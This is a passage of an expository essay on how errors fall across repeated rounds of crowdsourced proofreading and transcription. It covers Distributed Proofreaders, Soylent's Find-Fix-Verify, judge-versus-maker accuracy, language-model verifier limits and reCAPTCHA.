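| 10 | 37 | 5 | 5 |

The number of words volunteers changed fell steeply until the fourth round and then rose again. In the sixth round, one volunteer changed a very large number of ellipses, against the book's instructions. In the seventh, several people changed ellipses, hyphens, dashes and italics. By the tenth, nearly half of the volunteers' new notes in the text were about other notes.

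The volunteers estimated the floor in two ways, using all the books. First, they plotted the share of words each round changed against the share changed in the round before, and fitted a line. The line predicts that a round changing 1 percent of the words will be followed by one changing about 0.27 percent, but a round changing 0.1 percent will be followed by one changing about 0.07 percent. It predicts no further decline once a round changes 1 word in 2,330.

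Second, they measured rework, meaning changes that later volunteers undid. If one person joins a hyphenated word and the next splits it again, the text has been changed twice but is back where it started. The volunteers added up the changes from all the rounds, subtracted the difference between the first and last versions, and divided by the number of rounds. They report the result as 1 word in 1,520, although their decimal figure is closer to 1 in 1,590.

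The second estimate is more convincing. The volunteers fitted their line to only 80 rounds, and random variation between rounds flattens such a line and can make a floor appear where none exists. Rework doesn't have that weakness because it counts reversals directly. The floor also varied from book to book, and in *The Planet Strappers* the rate of altered words never fell below about 1 in 900.

Both estimates support the volunteers' conclusion that "Proof until there are no more changes" is not a workable rule for P1. But the estimates measure changes, and many changes did not correct errors. By the stricter count, the volunteers removed nearly all the scanning errors from *The Planet Strappers* and found none in the tenth round. Most of their late corrections were of misprints in the original book, which a faithful transcription might keep. So a reader would probably have noticed little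 difference between the fourth and tenth versions, apart from the ellipses.

This analysis is the volunteers' own, from wiki pages where they also argue about how to count. One of them used a more direct measure, the number of significant errors left in 1,241 pages that had completed the second or third round, and found 100, or one in about 18,500 characters (roughly 3,100 words). The true number is probably higher, because the check could count only errors that somebody had noticed. Distributed Proofreaders' *Confidence in Page Tests* gives these figures and also reports that 57 percent of another 3,462 pages did not change at all after P1. Most of the reading in the later rounds was of pages that were already finished, but nobody could have said in advance which pages those were.

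### The errors that remain are harder to find

*The Planet Strappers* also went through the normal sequence of P1, P2 and P3, so the volunteers could compare that sequence with three rounds of P1. Both versions had the same first round, which removed 75 percent of the 274 errors in the stricter count. The second round removed 75 percent of the remaining errors, whether beginners or qualified volunteers did it. The third round removed 44 percent of the errors still left when it was P1, and 50 percent when it was P3. Ten known errors remained after three rounds of P1, and nine after the normal sequence.

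In this one book, three rounds open to beginners did about as well as three rounds with increasingly qualified people. But the stricter count excluded about 90 percent of the problems in the text, including 715 words hyphenated at the end of a line. Excluding those hyphens was reasonable if software can remove them, but some volunteers objected that a stray hyphen makes a word impossible to search for.

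The drop in the third round means that d is not constant, although the simple model assumes it is. Distributed Proofreaders' figures fit two explanations that the volunteers discuss. Easy errors may disappear first and leave the hard ones, or people may stop paying attention when a page seems clean. A project could test for the second by planting obvious errors in clean pages. If people missed errors that they would have caught on a messier page, inattention would be at least part of the cause.

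Some errors were hard to see. In the eighth round, somebody found a scanning error that seven earlier rounds had missed, along with a mistake that a previous volunteer had introduced.

Tierney (1983), in *The Hazards of Optimal Proofreading*, showed how much it matters that some errors are harder to catch than others. Most people notice "adn" or "hte" at once, but may easily miss a misspelled word in the title of a German mathematics journal, or a reference to the wrong equation. If every error has a 90 percent chance of being caught in each reading, only 1 in 10,000 survives four readings. Tierney kept the average at 90 percent but let the chance vary from error to error. In the more variable of two cases, 22 times as many errors survived. When the average was 75 percent, 3 to 4 times as many survived as when every error had a 75 percent chance.

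The reason is that the average changes as the work proceeds. After one reading, the surviving errors are mostly the ones people tend to miss, so the next reader catches a smaller share of them. A project that measures d in the first round and assumes it stays the same will therefore stop too early, or at least be too confident when it stops.

### Estimating what two readers missed

The last section used the overlap between two readers' lists to estimate how many errors both had missed. The mathematician George Pólya derived the formula in a one-page note, Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*. The first reader finds A errors, the second finds B, and C of these are the same. The number that neither has found is roughly

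(A − C)(B − C)/C

Suppose the text has M errors, and the first reader notices each one with probability p and the second with probability q. Then A should be close to Mp and B close to Mq. If the readers notice errors independently, C should be close to Mpq, so AB/C is close to M. Subtracting the A + B − C errors they have already found gives the formula. The second reader's list serves as a sample of the errors, and the share of it that the first reader also found estimates p.

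According to Cut the Knot's *Proofreading Example*, a reader pointed out in 1976 that Deming and Chandra Sekar had published the same estimate before Pólya, in 1949, and that demographers used it to count events such as births and deaths.

The formula can be applied to the second round of *The Planet Strappers* because the P1 and P2 volunteers started from the same text. Each group found 55 errors, 40 of which were the same, so the formula estimates that both missed 15 × 15 / 40, or 5.6 errors. The wiki calls this far too low because roughly three times as many known errors remained. But that seems to refer to the 18 errors that each group left in its own version. The other group had found 15 of those, so only three known errors had escaped both. There may have been others that nobody ever found, so we can't tell from this book whether the estimate was right.

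There is still good reason to expect the formula to underestimate the number of errors left. Suppose two readers check a text with 80 easy errors, which each reader catches 90 percent of the time, and 20 hard ones, which each catches 30 percent of the time. Each reader will find about 78 errors, and about 67 will be on both lists. The formula then gives an estimate of about two remaining errors, when the true number is about eleven. The lists overlap heavily because both consist mainly of easy errors, which makes the readers seem better at finding the remaining errors than they are.

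Tierney suggested sorting errors into categories that are about equally hard to notice and counting each category separately. In the example, separate estimates for the easy and hard errors would be right on average. But the estimate is erratic when the counts are small. If two readers each find eight errors, the formula gives 1.8 errors remaining when five were found by both, 4 when four were, and 8.3 when three were.

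This method doesn't work for a chain of corrections, because the second reader never sees the errors the first has already fixed. The project would have to save the earlier text and give it to another person. This happened with *The Planet Strappers*, though only as an unintended result of the design.

An estimate of the remaining errors helps in deciding whether to run another round. Tierney restates a rule from earlier work, which is to stop when the errors that the next reading should catch are worth less than the reading costs. Volunteers at Distributed Proofreaders guessed that correcting a published error takes 47 minutes of people's time, including the complaint and the reply. They read about one word every 0.4 seconds, so they could proofread 7,050 words in that time. By that reckoning, another round is worthwhile if it removes more than one error per 7,050 words. The volunteers also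 noticed that the published stopping rules they read ignore newly introduced errors. A project should count only the net reduction, dE − i, which is zero at the floor no matter how many corrections people are still making.

### When workers build on one another

Proofreaders correct the text to match a printed page. Other tasks give workers more opportunity to build on earlier answers, or to be misled by them. Little and colleagues compared serial and parallel work on three such tasks, including the photograph descriptions and blurred text mentioned earlier.

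For each of 30 photographs, six workers wrote descriptions from scratch, while another six worked in turn, each starting from the best description so far. After each attempt, five voters chose between the new description and the previous best. Other workers then rated the winning descriptions from 1 to 10. Those written in turn averaged 7.9 and those written from scratch averaged 7.4, a difference that would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time.

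Length probably explains the gain. The serial descriptions averaged 336 characters and the parallel ones 241, and longer descriptions got higher ratings. When the researchers controlled for length, the difference in ratings disappeared. The improvement is still real, since a factual description is usually better with more facts. Workers in the chain spent about as long as those who started from nothing, but they could use the time to add details. About 31 percent of them mainly added text at the end, 27 percent reworked or expanded what was there, and only 17 percent started over.

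The votes also protected the chain from bad edits. In the proofreading model, every new mistake goes into the next version, but here a worse description had to win a vote first. That lowers i, though five votes after every edit would be expensive for a whole book.

In the second task, workers invented names for six imaginary companies, five names each. Those in the chain could see all the earlier suggestions. Their names were rated slightly higher on average, 6.4 against 6.2 for the parallel workers' names, and names from the last workers in the chain averaged 6.7. But the parallel workers produced the best name for four of the six companies. For a headphone seller, their best was "music brain," rated 8.3, while the best from the chain was "Easy on the Ears," rated 7.3.

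Seeing other people's suggestions seems to have made workers less adventurous. For an online chat company, the first worker in the chain used "chat" in all five names, and so did the next two. The corresponding workers in the parallel group used it in 3 names out of 15. A company needs only one name, so a low average matters little if someone can pick out the best suggestion. Four wins out of six companies is weak evidence, however, and the wider spread of ratings in the parallel group is better support.

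### How early guesses mislead

The blurred-text task was the closest of the three to ordinary transcription. Little and colleagues wrote 12 passages, blurred them until some words were illegible on their own, and had 16 workers try each passage in each condition. Workers in the chain saw the latest guess for every word, which the researchers expected to help, much as a half-finished crossword helps the next person finish it.

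Overall, the most common guesses were right for 65 percent of the words in the serial condition and 62 percent in the parallel one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If a perfect judge had picked the right word whenever anybody had guessed it, the parallel group would have scored higher, 76 percent to 71. That difference could also be due to chance, but it fits the results for company names, where working alone produced more variety.

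Repeated correction failed on one passage, which began "Please do not touch anything in this house" and warned that everything was old and expensive. The first eight workers turned it into a friendly message that everything was going fine and that the reader should ask for anything they needed. The next eight barely changed the text, and only 30 percent of its words were right. Several people in the parallel group had read the same passage almost perfectly, so the blur didn't cause the errors. The wrong words made sense together, so later workers had reason to keep them and to guess new words that fitted.

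In the model's terms, d had fallen almost to zero for that passage. One worker wrote that another passage was "distracting with the words filled in." Little (2011), in *Programming with Human Computation*, also observed that workers seemed reluctant to change earlier guesses. Reading in a chain had at first appeared to save time, averaging 130 seconds against 159, but when Little retested the difference in this later work, it was no longer statistically significant.

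Professionals can also be too trusting. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked the errors in news translations, then they or a colleague revised the marks. The revisers mostly found errors that the first pass had missed. Those who reviewed their own work added 30 to 41 percent more marks, and those who reviewed a colleague's added 55 to 59 percent.

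The researchers also planted false marks on words that three earlier annotators had all accepted. The revisers left 13 percent of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English translations and 25 percent in English–German ones. A few revisers, including one who kept 79 percent, accounted for much of the false marking that remained. Even so, revision seems to have improved the work overall. After two separate groups of annotators had revised their marks, they agreed more often about which of two translations was better. Agreement rose from 53 to 57 percent for Chinese–English and from 57 to 66 percent for English–German. The groups had not seen each other's marks, so copying can't explain the rise, though agreement doesn't prove accuracy.

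### Letters to the abolitionists

A larger comparison used handwritten letters instead of blurred print. In *Individual vs. Collaborative Methods of Crowdsourced Transcription*, Blickhan, Krawczyk and colleagues tested two ways of transcribing the Boston Public Library's collection of letters from the American anti-slavery movement. The letters were on Zooniverse, a website where volunteers help with research. Zooniverse had always kept its volunteers' answers separate and combined them afterwards.

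From January to September 2018, one group of volunteers worked in the usual way. The other group could click on a line to see what earlier volunteers had typed, then accept it, edit it or type something else. A program still combined everyone's versions by choosing the most common word at each position, so the checking was only partly serial. In both groups, a line was finished when an average of three people agreed on each word.

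An expert transcribed five of the letters, 19 pages in all, and the researchers counted how many characters would have to change in each group's version to match the expert's. The group that could see earlier work came closer to the expert's version on 14 pages, tied on one and did worse on four, by at most about 1.5 percentage points. A difference this consistent would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time if the pages were independent, but several pages came from each letter, in the same handwriting, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

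Three pages had much larger gaps than the rest, mainly because of technical problems rather than transcription skill. One page was missing from the first group's results because of a technical fault. The other two belonged to a letter written around a small printed circular. The program that matched up different people's lines treated all lines as about the same height, so it merged several lines of small print into one. It produced nonsense from both groups' work and even from the expert's.

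There was also a real difference on those two pages. Many volunteers who worked alone skipped the cramped handwriting near the bottom, and the system retired the pages after 15 people had worked on them, even though some lines were unfinished. Volunteers who could see other people's attempts were more willing to try. Without the three pages, this second group was closer to the expert on 11 of 16 pages, and the statistical result became stronger because the remaining differences were more consistent. The second group therefore had an advantage even without the line-matching failures, which made it look larger than it was.

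The second group was also faster. With slightly fewer registered volunteers, it completed 31 percent more lines, and it had finished all its letters by late October 2018, when the first group was not yet halfway through. This was partly because of the rules. When volunteers opened the list of earlier transcriptions, they accepted one unchanged about 81 percent of the time, and each acceptance counted toward the three people needed to finish a line. A line could therefore be finished after one person transcribed it and two others accepted that version. This is much weaker evidence that the line is right than three matching transcriptions from people working alone.

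The two groups were not perfectly matched, either. The system assigned registered volunteers to one or the other, but sent everyone who had not logged in to the group that worked alone. Occasional visitors may well have been less careful, which would have made working alone look worse than it is. Zooniverse's decision to close the work-alone version after the experiment was still reasonable, because the other group worked faster and the quality of its work was at least as good.

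### Which form suits which task

Serial checking works best when checkers can compare the current version with something fixed, such as a page image, and can spot mistakes without being told where they are. It also avoids merging, which went wrong with some of the abolitionist letters. It suits descriptions and other work that improves as people add to it, as long as someone checks whether each new version is better.

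Translation may belong in the same group. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites work by Ambati and colleagues in which three successive phases produced better translations than five people working separately, and adds that the phases can involve people with different levels of skill. Professional post-editing, in which one or two translators in turn correct a machine translation, relies on the same idea.

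Parallel work is better for short items whose answers a program can count, and for tasks such as naming a company, where only the best answer matters. It is also safer when one wrong guess makes another more likely, as in the blurred passages. As a compromise for those cases, Little and colleagues suggest starting several separate chains and continuing only the best one. A chain that had turned a warning into an invitation could then have been dropped for one without that error.

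Data entry also suits parallel work. *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* describes an experiment in which 412 students looked for planted errors in data from 20 sheets. The "key and verify" method caught substantially more errors than looking over the first copy or reading it aloud, but it took longer. Students using this method made their mistakes while resolving differences between the two copies. They made the copies match each other instead of the original sheet, sometimes by adding a new error. The recommended remedy is to have a different person settle the mismatches.

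A project can also begin with serial checking and later switch to accepting only corrections that two people agree on. Distributed Proofreaders considered this method, in which two people correct the same version separately and only the changes both made are kept. With the earlier figures of d = 0.6 and one new error per checker, it is a poor way to start. Both people would catch only 36 percent of the errors, so a page with 20 would still have about 13, compared with 4.6 after two ordinary rounds. The method does better when few errors remain, because two people seldom introduce the same new mistake. It would reduce a page with two errors to about 1.3, while two ordinary rounds would leave 1.7.

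Volunteers will sometimes make the same mistake if they misunderstand the same instruction. In the repeated P1 rounds, most of the pointless changes came from confusion about how to type hyphens and ellipses, and two confused volunteers could easily have agreed on the same wrong version. The project needed a clearer rule for these cases.

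## Separating finding, fixing and judging

In a chain of corrections, the same person decides what is wrong, rewrites it and approves the result. Soylent, an experimental add-on for Microsoft Word, gave those jobs to different people, using a method called Find-Fix-Verify (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010). A writer could select a passage and have Mechanical Turk workers proofread or shorten it.

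### From a paragraph to a vote

Suppose a writer wants a shorter paragraph. In the Find stage, ten workers read it, and each marks at least one place that could be trimmed. The program keeps every place that at least two of them (20 percent) marked. In the Fix stage, about five workers see the whole paragraph with one of those places highlighted, and they can edit only the highlighted part. In the Verify stage, about five new workers see the rewrites in random order and vote on them.

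The vote depends on what the writer needs. For proofreading, workers vote for the best correction, which becomes the default replacement. For shortening, they mark rewrites that contain errors or change the meaning, and the program discards any that a majority marked. The writer then moves a slider to set the length, and the program combines the remaining rewrites to match it.

Requiring only two of ten workers to mark a place is a low bar, but a place missed in the first stage never reaches the later ones. If each worker has a one in five chance of marking a certain error, at least two of ten will mark it 62 percent of the time. Six or more will mark it less than 1 percent of the time, so a majority rule would miss nearly all such errors.

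A low bar also lets through places that need no work, and workers must be paid for five rewrites and five votes on each one. In *BudgetFix*, Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues (2014) criticize the fixed 20 percent rule for this reason. Their program keeps only the place marked most often and those marked almost as often, and it stops buying rewrites for places where workers keep answering that nothing is wrong. They report similar accuracy to Soylent's method at 32 percent lower cost on average. However, they assume that each sentence contains exactly one mistake, and their rule could easily drop a subtle error when the sentence also contains a glaring one.

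### Workers who do too little or too much

Bernstein and colleagues designed the stages around two types of worker they often encountered. They called the first the "Lazy Turker," who does just enough to get paid. When they gave workers a paragraph about the novel *Of Mice and Men* that was full of mistakes, one worker corrected only the spelling of "comradeship," the only word that a web browser would have underlined.

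A worker who both finds and fixes errors can pick the easiest one. Under Find-Fix-Verify, the person fixing an error doesn't choose it, so even someone who wants to do little has to work on the highlighted passage. The split also helps the program combine people's work. If five people each edited a whole paragraph, it would be hard to tell which edits addressed the same problem.

The other type was the "Eager Beaver," who did more than the task required. One such worker, asked to reword a phrase, replaced "dominant" with a string of ten alternatives, which made the sentence ungrammatical. Others left comments or reformatted paragraphs. Restricting each edit to a highlighted passage limits the damage an overeager worker can do.

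Some workers introduced errors while trying to help, such as shortening the novel's title to *Of Mice* or calling it a movie. They presumably thought their changes were right, so the program bars workers from voting on their own rewrites.

Bernstein and colleagues based their rule of thumb, that roughly 30 percent of answers to open-ended tasks are poor, on dozens of experiments. In Soylent's tests, 29 percent of the suggested shortenings were ungrammatical. When people used Soylent to request other jobs, such as changing a story to the present tense, 29 percent of the results contained a mistake. But 45 percent of the suggested proofreading corrections were ungrammatical, so the rate depends on the task.

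Splitting the work can produce edits that conflict. When two workers shortened different parts of one technical sentence, one cut an explanation in parentheses and the other kept the parentheses but cut the phrase they explained. Each edit made sense alone, but the two halves of the sentence no longer matched. Kittur (2015), introducing a later version of the paper, also notes that quality can suffer when a change affects a large area or several related places. According to that version, the method may also frustrate skilled workers, who can't easily make large changes.

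Repairs to AI-written software seem to have a similar problem. *Detect--Repair--Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) examines a cycle in which a model finds a fault, repairs it and tests the result. Repeating the cycle improved some programs, but the benefit was clearer for single files than for whole projects.

### What it caught and what it cost

Bernstein and colleagues tested the proofreader on five short texts in which they had counted 49 errors. The crowd found 33 of them and fixed 29. Word's checker found 15, and the two together found 40, or 82 percent. Each of the four errors that the crowd found but didn't fix was in the same place as a more obvious error, and workers fixed only the obvious one.

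The researchers conclude that Word and the crowd tended to find different errors. But they had chosen one of the five texts, which contained nine of the 49 errors, because Word's checker found nothing wrong with it. On the other four texts, the crowd found 24 of the 40 errors, Word found 15, and eight of these were found by both. If the two had worked independently, they would have had about nine in common. This suggests that their misses were roughly independent, which is still better than the overlap between similar checkers described earlier.

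Proofreading all five texts cost $17.22, or about 59 cents per error fixed. Shortening was cheaper, averaging $1.41 per paragraph: 55 cents for finding about two places to cut, 48 cents for rewriting them and 38 cents for the votes. The shortened paragraphs were 78 to 90 percent of their original length. Workers spent a median total of about two minutes on each shortening across the three stages, but the writer waited another 18.5 minutes for people to accept the tasks.

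The proofreader also caught an error in the paper that described it. Eight authors, six reviewers and Word's grammar checker had all missed an "introduce" that should have been "introducing."

### How much an approval is worth

Judges can make two kinds of mistake, accepting a wrong answer or rejecting a right one. Let p be the share of the makers' answers that are right, t the share of right answers that the judges accept, and f the share of wrong answers that they accept. Out of all answers, a share pt is right and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted answers that are right is therefore

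pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is right by t/f, as with the biased judge's votes earlier. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that the judges therefore limit the gain from one check, however good or bad the makers are. If t and f are equal, acceptance provides no information, and if f is zero, every accepted answer is right.

In Soylent's shortening test, the researchers checked the grammar of 126 suggested rewrites and compared the results with the outcome of the vote.

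| | Kept | Removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 74 | 15 | 89 |
| Ungrammatical | 18 | 19 | 37 |
| Total | 92 | 34 | 126 |

Here p, the share of rewrites that were grammatical before voting, is 89/126, or 71 percent. The voters accepted 83 percent of the grammatical rewrites and 49 percent of the ungrammatical ones, so their approval multiplied the odds that a rewrite was grammatical by only 1.7. The share of ungrammatical rewrites fell from 29 percent before voting to just under 20 percent among those accepted.

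Voters made 33 mistakes, keeping 18 bad rewrites and removing 15 good ones. Bernstein and colleagues report this error rate as 33/137, or 26.1 percent, but 33/137 is 24.1 percent. They describe 126 rewrites, which would give 26.2 percent, so 137 is probably a misprint. Accepting every rewrite without a vote would have produced 37 mistakes, only four more.

The vote could still be worthwhile, because a bad sentence in the finished document usually does more harm than losing one good rewrite out of several. The count also covers only grammar, and the voters may have removed some of the 15 grammatical rewrites for changing the meaning.

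The voting instructions may explain part of the poor result. Each voter had to mark at least one rewrite with errors and at least one that changed the meaning. If a list contained three ungrammatical rewrites and each voter marked only the required one, the votes could be split so that none of the three reached a majority. If a list contained no bad rewrites, voters still had to mark something. A separate yes-or-no question about each rewrite would avoid both problems, though it would take longer.

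A majority of voters let through 18 of Soylent's 37 bad rewrites, so more votes of the same kind would probably not have helped much. To prove that their method works, Tran-Thanh and colleagues assume that most people reject a wrong correction, but most voters did not reject those 18. Word's grammar checker was more useful as an extra judge. It caught only 13 of the 37 by itself, but it and the voters together caught 24.

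### Choosing the best or removing the bad

The proofreading vote seems to have gone much better. Workers suggested 62 different corrections, of which 28 were ungrammatical, but the winning suggestions fixed 29 of the 33 errors found, or 88 percent. Bernstein and colleagues take this as a sign that workers are much better at judging than at writing.

But proofreading voters had an easier job than shortening voters, because they only had to choose the best suggestion. Suppose a voter notices half of all grammatical mistakes and never objects to a correct sentence. When five such voters judge a faulty sentence by itself, a majority lets it through half the time. If they instead see it beside a correct sentence, those who notice the mistake choose the correct one, and those who miss it choose at random. Each voter is then right 75 percent of the time, and the majority is right 90 percent of the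 time.

The same voters can look careless when filtering corrections and capable when choosing the best one. Choosing the best also doesn't require them to agree on how good a sentence must be to pass. Passing over a good correction does no harm if they choose another good one, whereas every mistake in filtering either lets an error through or discards a good correction.

As in the tournament of translations, voters can pick a good answer only if someone has supplied one. If 45 percent of suggestions are bad and four people make suggestions independently, all four will be bad about 4 percent of the time. Voters who had to pick one would then put a bad suggestion into the document, while a good filter would reject them all. Including the original text as an option would help, at least when it is better than the suggestions.

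The 45 percent figure may also make the voters' achievement look larger than it was, because the researchers counted each different correction only once. If three workers wrote the same right answer and two wrote different wrong ones, that would count as one good suggestion and two bad ones, even though most of the workers were right.

Experiments with language models give mixed results on the same choice. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) generates up to 64 attempts at each question and compares taking the attempt that a combination of model judges scores highest with picking at random from the attempts that a judge accepts. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the highest-scoring attempt was right 86 to 93 percent of the time, and an accepted attempt about 81 percent. On graduate-level science questions, the highest-scoring attempt was right only about 43 percent of the time, while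 an attempt accepted by a single judge was right 46 to 49 percent of the time. With more attempts, the highest score moves closer to the top of the scale, so choosing by score fails when the most convincing answers are often wrong.

### Is judging easier than making?

The usual argument is that judging an answer is easier than producing one because it takes less search. A person solving a crossword clue may have to think of many words, while someone checking a proposed answer has only one to consider. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) makes this argument and adds that the advantage should be greatest in creative work, where an answer has to be both good and new. In principle, anyone who can judge answers can also produce one by proposing candidates until one passes, but they may have to try many.

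Many microtasks involve little searching, so judging an answer may not be much easier than producing one. Someone checking a transcription against a scan doesn't have to type it, but still has to read the same smudged words as the typist. If the typist has mistaken "hear" for "bear," seeing "bear" may also make the smudged "h" look more like a "b." Similarly, a person who doesn't know the year of a battle can't easily tell whether 1643 is right, because the answer contains no working to check. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites an earlier study that found no advantage for judging when a language model answered general-knowledge questions, but it disputes that this is true of facts in general.

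Making can even be easier than judging when there are many right answers. A maker needs only one and can choose a safe one, while a judge has to assess whatever the maker produced, including borderline answers. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares this to a large dartboard, which is easy to hit but whose exact edge can be hard to trace. Most people can write a grammatical sentence about a barn, but far fewer can say whether "Neither of the barns were painted" is acceptable.

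Nearly correct work can also take a lot of effort to judge. In Soylent's tests of other jobs, workers understood the request 88 percent of the time but produced a flawless result only 71 percent of the time. When changing a story's tense, for example, some missed a single verb. To find that verb, a judge has to read the whole story about as carefully as the worker should have.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) tested the claim directly with 195 people, using school-level mathematics problems. Each person solved three problems and graded nine worked solutions to other problems.

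| Task | Correct (%) |
|---|---|
| Solving a problem | 80.8 |
| Grading a correct solution | 83.1 |
| Grading a solution with a wrong answer | 80.3 |
| Grading flawed reasoning with a right answer | 74.5 |

People were faster at grading than at solving, but hardly more accurate. They graded worst, and were close to guessing, when a solution reached the right answer but the researchers had removed a necessary step from it.

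These results suggest that judging can have an advantage mostly because it is cheaper, and they show that judges don't have to be better than makers to be useful. If people with these accuracies solved problems and others graded the results, with p = 0.808, t = 0.831 and f = 0.197, about 95 percent of the accepted answers would be right, up from 81 percent, while 29 percent of all answers would go back for another attempt. The gain would be smaller if the same problems confused both solvers and graders. The researchers also had a language model write the solutions with wrong answers, and people's own mistakes might be harder to spot.

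The gap between solving problems and grading solutions was much larger for the language models in the study. All nine solved at least 94.7 percent of the problems, but when a solution had the right answer and flawed reasoning, the share they graded correctly ranged from 25 percent for OpenAI's o1 to 83 percent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The models often solved the problem themselves, matched the answer and missed the faulty steps. This matters for requesters who will reuse the reasoning, though it may not for those who need only the final answer.

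*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers evidence for the other side. Three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then judged each step of their own work. The share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had written correctly. This shows only that the models did better than approving every step, which is a fairly low bar. If 70 percent of a model's steps are right and it approves them all, it will also judge 70 percent correctly. Soylent's voters also did better than blanket approval, with 74 percent of their decisions correct against 71 percent for accepting every rewrite.

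### Why more attempts stop helping

When a judge rejects an answer, the requester can ask for another and repeat until one passes. This does not guarantee reliable work from unreliable makers, because every new attempt is another chance for the judge to accept a wrong answer.

Suppose makers are right 30 percent of the time, and the judge accepts 90 percent of right answers and 20 percent of wrong ones. Each attempt then has a 27 percent chance of producing an accepted right answer and a 14 percent chance of producing an accepted wrong one. The chance that any answer is accepted is s = pt + (1 − p)f, or 41 percent. After up to N attempts, the requester has a right answer with probability

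(pt/s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt would be right (%) | Right answer accepted (%) | Wrong answer accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 27.0 | 14.0 |
| 3 | 65.7 | 52.3 | 27.1 |
| 5 | 83.2 | 61.1 | 31.7 |
| 10 | 97.2 | 65.5 | 34.0 |
| 20 | 99.9 | 65.9 | 34.1 |

The second factor in the formula approaches 1 as attempts are added, so success can't exceed pt/s, the share of accepted answers that are right. In this example the cap is 66 percent, even though twenty attempts almost always include a right answer. Extra attempts mainly reduce the number of items left without an accepted answer. Formal mathematical proofs are an exception. Proof-checking software practically never accepts a wrong proof, so the cap doesn't apply.

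*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) made this argument about language models that write programs. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan accepted any program that passed a short set of tests, then used a much larger set to see which were correct. Accepted programs from weaker models were wrong more often. For several of these models, even unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by the stronger GPT-4o.

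Iyengar's results seem to contradict this, but the two findings are percentages of different things. Iyengar measured the share of wrong programs that passed the short tests, which was higher for stronger models and ranged from 1.5 percent for the old Vicuna-7B to 31 percent for GPT-4o. Suppose a weak and a strong model with those rates each write 1,000 programs, and the weak one gets 100 right and the strong one 900. About 14 of the weak model's 900 wrong programs pass, which is 12 percent of its accepted programs. The strong model has 31 of its 100 wrong programs pass, but they make up only 3 percent of its accepted programs. A requester who switches to a better maker should therefore expect fewer mistakes, but the mistakes will be harder to catch with the old checks.

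The table is calculated as if every item were equally hard. In practice, makers soon get the easy items right, so later attempts go mostly to items they usually get wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that the more attempts it took to get an accepted program, the more likely that program was to be wrong. When they set the penalty for a wrong program at four times the benefit of a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in that test, even with no penalty for the attempts themselves.

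People who rechecked accepted answers saw the same pattern in mathematics. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped problems by how many attempts a model needed before an automatic checker accepted an answer. Human experts judged 28 percent of the accepted answers wrong after two attempts, 35 percent after three or four, and 49 percent after five to eight. Two language models that rechecked the answers found less than half as many errors as the experts in most groups. A requester who records the number of attempts can use it to decide which accepted answers to recheck.

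Adding judges raises the cap only if they reject wrong answers that the others accept. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) treats f as a property of the individual answer, since some mistakes fool almost everyone and others almost no one. In Iyengar's mathematics data, at least six of eight model judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. Going from one judgment to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of right answers from 93.1 to 95.5 percent and of wrong ones from 50.7 to 53.4 percent, so overall success hardly changed. On the science questions, nine judgments raised overall success by 4.8 percentage points with 64 attempts. More judges raise the share of accepted answers that are right only when they increase t by a larger factor than f.

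A stricter judge can also raise the cap, if the requester can afford more attempts. Suppose the judge in the example above now accepts only 45 percent of right answers and 5 percent of wrong ones. The cap rises from 66 to 79 percent. With one attempt, the strict judge yields a right answer 13.5 percent of the time, half as often as the lenient one. With ten attempts the two are about even, and with twenty the strict judge yields a right answer 77.5 percent of the time, compared with 65.9 percent for the lenient one.

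Iyengar found the same tradeoff when a model judged AI-written repairs to real software. With one attempt per problem, discarding repairs the judge rated below 0.5 lowered the share of problems solved from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the judge rejected good repairs and there were no others to replace them. Iyengar's planning program chose the threshold using a small set of problems with known results. It used no judge for one attempt, a lenient one for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

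## People checking machine drafts

In Soylent, some people rewrote text and others judged the rewrites. When software writes the first version, each draft costs almost nothing, so nearly all the money goes to the people who check the drafts. There are usually more drafts than they can read. The requester has to decide which drafts people see, and whether those people correct a draft, vote on it or answer without seeing it.

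### Typing the words that software couldn't read

reCAPTCHA showed people only the doubtful words and hid the software's guesses. In 2008, von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues, in *reCAPTCHA*, described how it worked. Two text-reading programs read each scanned page, and the system compared their results. It flagged any word that the two programs read differently or that was not in an English dictionary, which came to about a quarter of the words in a book.

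Visitors to a website saw a flagged word as a distorted image, next to a control word whose spelling was already on record. If they typed the control word correctly, their other answer counted as one vote. Each program's guess counted as half a vote, and a spelling needed 2.5 votes to win. Two people were therefore enough if they typed the same spelling and one of the programs had also produced it. If neither program had, a third person had to type the same spelling.

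Suppose one program reads the faded word as "hear" and the other as "bear." If two visitors type "hear," it wins with 2.5 votes. If one types "hear" and the other "bear," the two readings are tied at 1.5, and a third visitor who types either one breaks the tie. According to von Ahn and colleagues, the exact weights mattered little as long as a person's answer counted for more than a program's.

Two people settled 67.9 percent of the flagged words, and three settled another 17.9 percent. Only 4.1 percent needed six or more, including words that the system discarded as unreadable. That averages about 2.6 answers per flagged word, or about 0.65 human readings per word across a whole book, compared with two for "key and verify."

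The researchers tested the system on 50 articles from the New York Times archive, printed between 1860 and 1970 and containing 24,080 words.

| Method | Words wrong | Words right (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One text-reading program | 3,976 | 83.5 |
| reCAPTCHA | 216 | 99.1 |
| Professional transcription | 189 | 99.2 |

The results were impressively close, given that the professionals could use the surrounding sentence while the website visitors saw one word at a time. Both error counts are probably a little low, because the researchers checked the professional version only where it differed from reCAPTCHA's. A mistake that appeared in both would have counted as correct.

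### The words nobody checked

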